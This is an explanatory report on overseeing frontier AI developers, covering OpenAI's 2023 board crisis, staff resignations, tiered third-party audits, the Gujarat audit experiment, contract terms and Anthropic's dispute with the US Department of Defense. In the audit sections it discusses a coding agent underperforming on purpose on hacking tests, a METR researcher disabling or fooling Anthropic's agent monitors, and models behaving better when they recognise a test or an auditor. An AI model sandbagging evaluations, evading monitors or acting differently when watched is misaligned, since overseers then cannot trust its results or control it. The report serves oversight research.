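OpenAI's committee looks stronger for a dispute that must be settled in nine days, and outsiders can enforce its role. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor the company every quarter and sue if necessary. The committee's independence is less impressive. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must not serve on the company's board. The others may serve on both boards, so the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors may be held largely by those same directors.

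### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so, and no investor had a vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a job and was ready to hire anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

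The directors had barely explained the dismissal, so employees had little reason to take their side. A law firm's review in 2024 found that the directors had acted within their authority, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The crisis therefore did not test whether a board could block the release of a dangerous model. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, which would have left it little chance to object beforehand.

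The episode suggests that the power to remove a chief executive is hard to use when employees can move to a rival together. Anthropic's trust would face a similar difficulty, since its strongest power is to change the board. Delaying the coding agent for a month would affect staff far less, because they would keep their leader and most of the value of their shares. This is a good reason to give somebody a narrow power to delay a release, as OpenAI has done, and to have that person explain the decision to employees the same day.

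### Staff as a check

OpenAI's employees used their power in 2023 to protect the chief executive. Employees can also use that power to challenge management, and they often know about a problem before the board does. In the coding-agent example, a security engineer writes a memo about the agent's hacking skill and nothing happens, so the engineer needs somewhere else to take the concern.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients. At least one recipient is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the report is about that officer, one must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and the company promises to protect the people who make them. In February 2026, Anthropic internally introduced a revised procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be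 a violation.

These channels are mainly for reporting breaches of the policy, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so an engineer who thought the coding agent was too good at hacking might have no violation to report. Anthropic also describes a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, which would better suit the concern in the memo. But a forum mostly lets people be heard, and the engineer had already been heard, since everyone agreed with the memo.

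An employee whose objection goes no further inside the company can leave and speak publicly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. His posts, which warned people not to underestimate AI's power, reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

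A month later David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* he argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing products and fixing the problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted standards like those of nuclear power. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had also delayed a model release over safety concerns.

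Both men had direct experience, and Coxon made a sacrifice to be free to speak. But a resignation is a poor way to stop a particular release. It usually comes late, the person who leaves loses access to the evidence, and confidentiality often keeps the most useful details from the public. It also removes a critic from the company. The public hears more from people who leave than from those who saw the same evidence and stayed, so we can't infer from two resignations how most of the staff see the risk.

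Employers can make it riskier or safer for staff to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company, and it dropped the threat only after journalists reported it. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to prevent anyone from raising safety concerns, and some laws protect whistleblowers. Staff still run the risk that a warning will be treated as a leak. Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) notes that there was no reported connection with Robinson's departure. The dismissals may have been justified, but a security engineer deciding whether to send a worrying test result to a director would probably think of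 them.

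## What can an outside auditor establish?

Unlike employees who object to a release, an outside auditor doesn't depend on the company for a salary, so customers and regulators are more likely to believe its findings. But the auditor starts out knowing much less than the staff, and usually learns only what the company agrees to show.

### Testing, compliance checks and audits

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs. For the coding agent, an outsider could do any of these:

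- *Test the model*: set the agent loose on a practice network and report how often it breaks in.
- *Check compliance*: read the developer's safety framework and decision records, and report whether staff did what the framework requires.
- *Audit the organisation*: also examine the developer's other models, including those only its staff use, as well as its security, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

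A company can pass a compliance check even if its limit is far too high, as long as it stays within that limit. Anthropic commits in its policy to commissioning an outside check about once a year. The check covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

A test can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error" and describes several ways it can happen. The auditor might test the public version of the coding agent while one large customer has a version with the filters off. An engineer might loosen a filter a week after the test. The agent might refuse to attack a hospital when asked directly, but do it when another program gives it the task in small pieces. Or the product might be well protected while its weights sit on a poorly secured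 server, where a thief could take them and bypass the filters.

### Four levels of assurance

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They define *frontier AI auditing* as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some interest in creating demand for these audits.

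The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor takes less of what the company says on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Skills that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
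| 2: moderate | Several months; some access to the model's internals; unredacted safety cases, sample logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the auditor's monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
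| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself, and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level describes how much confidence the audit deserves, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already feasible, and they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. The main obstacle is confirming that the company has shown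 the auditor everything, because someone can carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. They compare level 4 to the inspections that verify arms control treaties.

They estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

### What two auditors could say about the coding agent

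Suppose the coding agent has scored below the developer's limit on hacking, and a level 1 auditor has three weeks to check that result. The agent fails to break into the practice network in ten attempts with the filters off. The filters stop all 300 of the auditor's simulated attacks. The auditor can fairly report that it found no evidence that the agent can reliably break into a corporate network.

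These results are useful, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. The 300 blocked attacks show with 95 percent confidence that the filters miss less than about 1 percent of attacks like the auditor's. The developer's framework requires a miss rate of 0.1 percent, and showing that would take about 3,000 attacks, all blocked. The auditor also has to take the company's word that every customer gets the same filters.

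An auditor at level 2 would check that the agent it tested is the one customers use. It would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, interview the people who ran them, and read the records of the release decision. It might find, for example, that the staff had run the hacking test four times and reported the lowest score. If it found no such problem, it could say that it had reproduced the developer's results and that the executives had followed the framework.

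It could also look for signs that the agent had underperformed on purpose. In the earlier calculation, a 50 percent chance that a strong agent would do this left the developer only 64 percent confident that a low-scoring agent was really weak. Suppose the auditor's methods expose four in five of the agents that fail on purpose, and never wrongly accuse a weak one. A strong agent would then get a low score without being caught 12.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05), and a clean result would support more confidence:

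0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.125) = 0.88

The estimated risk of major harm falls from about 1 in 4,800 a year to about 1 in 9,800, still just above the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the methods exposed nine in ten, the risk would be about 1 in 12,000 and the agent would pass. So the decision could depend on how good the auditor's methods are, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

Neither auditor could promise that the developer wasn't hiding a second version of the agent.

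### Access, and when findings expire

Auditors need to test the agent both with and without its safeguards. At higher levels they also need material such as training logs, incident reports and meeting notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies protect their secrets by having auditors work on company premises or devices, or by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, as companies do during mergers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as is normal in financial auditing.

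An outside auditor needs more than documents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions changed. If the developer gave the coding agent a new tool, the old finding would no longer cover the agent. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after releases and incidents, and use automated monitoring for settings that change constantly.

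There is no agreement on how large a change must be before it requires a new audit. An auditor who had to review every small update would never finish, but if small updates are all exempt, a year of them could produce a very different agent whose certificate is still valid.

### The Gujarat experiment

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when this arrangement changes.

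Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants that reported paying for an audit spent about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. This was well below what researchers estimated the measurements cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

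- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine solids in smoke. When engineers measured the same plants, they found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

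The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

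Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they can't separate the effects of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing.

### What carries over to AI

The same auditor can be lenient or fairly honest depending on who hires it, who pays it and who checks its work. AI developers and the public therefore shouldn't rely only on finding auditors of good character. A central pool would also be affordable. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of six leading developers would cost $6 million a year, a very small expense for companies of that size.

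Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to fund audits, including through insurers, regulators or a levy on the industry, but don't choose among them because there is little evidence beyond experiments like this one. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they propose that lead auditors should not own shares in the company or sell it consulting, and should wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

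Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two good testers can get very different hacking scores from the same agent if one gives it more time. A bonus for agreeing with the second tester could therefore penalise an auditor who found something the other missed. Random assignment is also difficult because there are so few AI auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could do much the same work, whereas a group that specialises in biological weapons can't easily replace one that tests hacking.

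The biggest difference between the Gujarat plants and AI developers is what happens after a bad report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest auditing probably reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on the reports. An AI developer that gets a bad report from an auditor it hired voluntarily may suffer only embarrassment.

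In both cases, behaviour during an audit may differ from behaviour at other times. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly on the day. A model that recognises a test can likewise behave better during it, without any help from the company.

### After Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which put auditors of public companies under a new oversight board that can investigate and fine them, but the audited company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator asked for a rule forcing companies to change auditors regularly, and Congress left it out.

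If AI companies go on choosing and paying their auditors, somebody else has to inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The board could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the measurements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. It is a fair question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and might well gain from stricter accreditation.

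AI auditors need this oversight more than accountants do, because they have so few potential clients. Under rules in other fields, a client counts as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides about 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17 percent from each.

### Outside reviews in 2026

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Brundage and colleagues count among the first level 1 audits. METR (2026) also had an unredacted version when it reviewed the later sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In reviews like these, the company writes the argument and METR looks for weaknesses. This takes less work than building a separate argument,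 but METR may miss a danger that the company has overlooked.

The reviews have had some effect. METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, then published an updated review covering changes it expected the company to make.

An outsider can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's public report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement wasn't false, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2, which matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling in the rate of progress.

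METR learned the most when it could run its own tests, which revealed two facts that a reviewer with only the risk report could not have discovered. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

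Outside Anthropic, the work is more scattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, concentrates on whether models deceive people. The British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues also knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

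### Who controls what the auditor publishes

Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms secret. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements, and METR now states its terms at the top of its reviews. Two reviews of the same Anthropic report, published about two weeks apart, show how much these terms can vary.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had extensive internal data for the work on automated research published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information.

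A veto does damage even if the company never uses it. The reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid one, and the public sees only the reviews that the company allowed. The November terms were much better, although they still allowed the heavy redactions mentioned earlier. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is reasonable because a safety review shouldn't help rivals speed up. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which gives readers some idea of what is missing.

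Anthropic's policy requires a full external review in only two cases. The first is when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that matters to the overall assessment. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The coding agent's skill at hacking would not trigger one by itself. The policy lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

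In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter asks companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published a month later, names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. A large consultancy may struggle to meet the rule about other business, because it earns much of its money helping clients adopt products like Anthropic's.

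### Closeness to the company

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This should let the team see more. But Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor also quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

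Auditors often have ties to the companies they examine before the work starts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR, which took part in the investigation, says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. Those two facts remove the most obvious conflict, but METR still needs the companies' permission to see anything.

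Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. The rule is sensible, but it gets harder to follow as the field's small group of experts moves between the same few employers. Inside access still seems worth the risk of capture, because METR could hardly have tested Anthropic's monitors from outside. Rotating the reviewers would reduce that risk.

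Models may also behave differently depending on who is testing them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models' behaviour varied with who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. A coding agent might therefore behave slightly more cautiously for an auditor with a company account than for an attacker. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

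### Are there enough auditors?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which most existing groups could not assemble alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialists and that academics train as auditors. They think the field could probably cover the lower levels broadly, but not the highest.

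Demand for audits is rising quickly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state, federal and industry plans, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If companies need audits sooner than good auditors can do them, some will buy cheap ones like those in Gujarat, where the going rate was too low to pay for the measurements.

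## What can contract terms do that company policies cannot?

Even a thorough audit covers the coding agent only as the developer ships it. A software company may then build the agent into its own product, give it new tools and sell access to clients the developer doesn't know about. The software company, in turn, doesn't know what data went into the model, how hard the testers tried to make it hack, or whether the filters will still be there next month.

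A safety framework does little about either problem, because it governs the developer's own staff and the developer can rewrite it. If one company breaks a contract term, the other can ask a court or an arbitrator to award damages or order compliance.

### What customers agree to

A *usage policy* lists what customers may and may not do with a model. The developer writes it alone, as it does the safety framework, but customers accept it as part of their contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply its usage policy to business customers and to those customers' own users. The terms also prohibit customers from reselling the service without approval and require them to answer reasonable questions about their identity and their use of it.

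For the coding agent, the policy might let customers attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but forbid attacks on anyone else's without the owner's permission. A filter can't always distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, because a hospital's security team and a criminal may type the same request. The contract lets the developer ask to see the hospital's written permission.

Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. It can terminate the contract for a breach only after giving 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. An attacker can do a lot of damage in 30 days, so the right to suspend matters more for safety. But if one client of the software company misuses the agent, suspending the company's account may cut off all its other clients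 too. A developer might hesitate to suspend a customer worth millions of dollars a year.

Software companies can use contracts to pass an AI company's terms on to their clients. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows a clause, found in three software agreements, that binds the client to the most current version of Anthropic's commercial terms. The client therefore accepts future changes by a company it may never have dealt with. OpenAI's terms also place duties on people who use its personal agents, called Dots. Since September 2026, users have had to set limits for these agents, monitor them and answer for their transactions, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an automated log of changes to companies' terms. Holding users responsible is fair enough for a purchase they asked for, but less so if the agent ignores a clear instruction.

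### What customers get in return

Anthropic makes customers few promises about its product. It provides its services "as is" and doesn't guarantee that outputs are accurate. Its terms also list the main documents that make up the agreement, and the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't one of them. If Anthropic broke that policy, a customer that had chosen Anthropic because of it would struggle to sue under this contract.

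A large buyer could ask for more, such as a *warranty* (a contractual promise about the product) that the filters will stay on and that the developer will follow its own framework. Someone other than a regulator could then enforce part of the framework. Such promises are probably rare. According to March 2025 figures from TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, cited by the website State of AI, only 17 percent of AI contracts even guaranteed that the product would match its documentation.

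Developers have been more generous with *indemnities*, which are promises to cover legal claims against someone else. By the end of 2023, the main developers were protecting business customers against intellectual property claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. OpenAI's *Service terms* still include this protection for API customers, with exceptions. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent had damaged someone else's network.

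Customers also indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their users' misuse. Under terms like these, if a client of the software company used the coding agent to break into the hospital and the hospital sued the developer, the software company would have to pay for the developer's defence and any damages. This gives the software company a strong reason to check its clients, which it can do much better than the developer. But a firm with ten employees would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a hospital's losses.

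Anthropic's standard terms give customers no right to audit the company. Anthropic instead points them to certifications and reports such as SOC 2, in which an outside accountant assesses a company's controls over areas such as data security. A SOC 2 report can help a customer decide whether to trust the developer with its code, but it doesn't assess whether the agent can break into a hospital's computer systems.

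The duty to report incidents also falls mainly on the customer, who must promptly tell Anthropic if someone seems to have compromised its account. Anthropic has no general duty under the commercial terms to warn customers that a safeguard has failed. Under a 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers when an update materially reduced what the service could do. That requirement wouldn't cover a broken filter, because the agent would seem to do more than before.

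### Where a $5 million loss ends up

Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. The limit applies to negligence, as far as the law allows, but not to the indemnities. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary, gives the same 12-month limit for OpenAI.

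Suppose the software company pays the developer $300,000 a year for the coding agent, and one of its clients, a medical billing firm, pays the software company $60,000 a year. Both contracts cap damages at 12 months' fees. The agent misreads an instruction and destroys the billing firm's systems, which costs the firm $5 million.

The billing firm might recover nothing, because much of its loss is lost data and lost business, which the exclusions cover. Even if arbitrators blame the developer and ignore the exclusions, the caps leave most of the loss with the client. The second column shows the outcome if the billing firm had persuaded the software company to accept a $2 million cap.

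| Who bears the loss | Both caps at 12 months' fees | Client has negotiated a $2 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | At most $60,000 | At most $300,000 |
| Software company | Nothing, if it recovers the full $60,000 | At least $1.7 million |
| Billing firm | $4.94 million | $3 million |

The billing firm's better contract costs the developer at most another $240,000. The software company bears most of the extra burden, although it didn't train the model and can't fix it.

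Liability caps are defensible because a developer couldn't sell cheap access to a million businesses if each could sue for unlimited damages. The billing firm could also have protected itself by keeping backups or refusing to let the agent delete anything. But a cap based on fees has no connection to the harm. If competition halves the price of the agent, the cap halves too, while the agent can destroy as much as before. Software contracts often set a higher cap for data breaches, and customers could reasonably ask for a similar one for failures only the developer can prevent, such as a filter it forgot to turn on.

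### What European rules add

The European Union's AI Act will settle some of these questions by law. Under Article 25, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of the models, tools and components inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A coding agent isn't normally high-risk, but if the software company used it to build a system that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first, the company would need such an agreement with the agent's developer.

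Article 25 also covers a customer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The customer takes on the provider's legal duties, and the original provider has to cooperate and hand over information. The original provider can avoid this duty to cooperate by adding a line to its terms that clearly rules out that kind of use.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The Act lets the EU's AI Office recommend voluntary template terms for the written agreements.

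Public buyers can use model clauses. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep documentation and cooperate with audits by the buyer. The clauses are voluntary, but if the supplier agreed to the full version, it would give a city council much more than Anthropic's standard terms do. The clauses leave liability to the rest of the contract, so a 12-month cap could still apply.

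### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A developer may be the weaker party in a contract with a very large customer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

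In autumn 2025, the Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

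The Department argued that the military's own leaders should decide how it fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also worried that Anthropic might alter Claude or disable it. As evidence, it cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

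On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which treats a company as a danger to national security, or invoke a law that treats it as essential and could compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

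Hegseth then applied the label under two laws. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted in April that the Department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company's main defence agreement had been worth up to $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

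The courts reached different results on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, although the Department remained free to choose another supplier. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

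The courts split partly because the two laws differ. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the appeals court read the other law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The judges also disagreed about motive. The appeals court's majority thought the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

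On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree to rehear the case.

Anthropic never sued the Department for breaking the two limits, so neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could have enforced them. The limits gave Anthropic a reason to refuse the new terms, but it lost the customer by refusing. They did not keep the US military from using AI in the ways they covered, because the Department could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told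 staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

The Department was right that a company's usage policy is a poor way to decide how a democracy wages war, but that is an argument for Congress to write the limits. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, and most large customers have no power to do anything worse to the supplier. Even so, if a bank that provided a third of the coding agent's revenue wanted the filters off, the developer's only real protection would be its willingness to lose the bank.

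### Terms nobody negotiates and breaches nobody sees

Most customers must accept the developer's terms or go without the product. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, so in that respect they are hardly more stable than a safety framework. Disputes go to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never learn that a term failed.

The developer also has to notice a breach before it can act on it. Suppose the coding agent has 50,000 business customers and ten of them secretly resell access to criminals. An automated check catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 percent of the honest customers, about 500 companies, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged accounts are guilty. The developer can't sensibly suspend them all, so it has to use its right to ask questions, and a criminal reseller will lie. A careful reseller will also spread the work over several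 accounts so that none of them looks unusual.

The hospital may be the first to find out about the attack, when its computers stop working. The contract's ban on attacking other people's systems exists largely for the hospital's benefit, but the hospital generally can't enforce it because it never signed the contract. If the hospital finds another legal ground to sue, the contract's damage caps don't apply to its claim.

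## Who pays when harm occurs, and does that make developers more careful?

A hospital that has no contract with the developer can still sue under *tort law*, which lets people claim compensation from someone who has wrongfully harmed them. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, American tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care, and a company owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk. A successful claim would cover the hospital's losses, and the risk of one might make the developer more careful before the release.

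### Three ways to sue over the break-in

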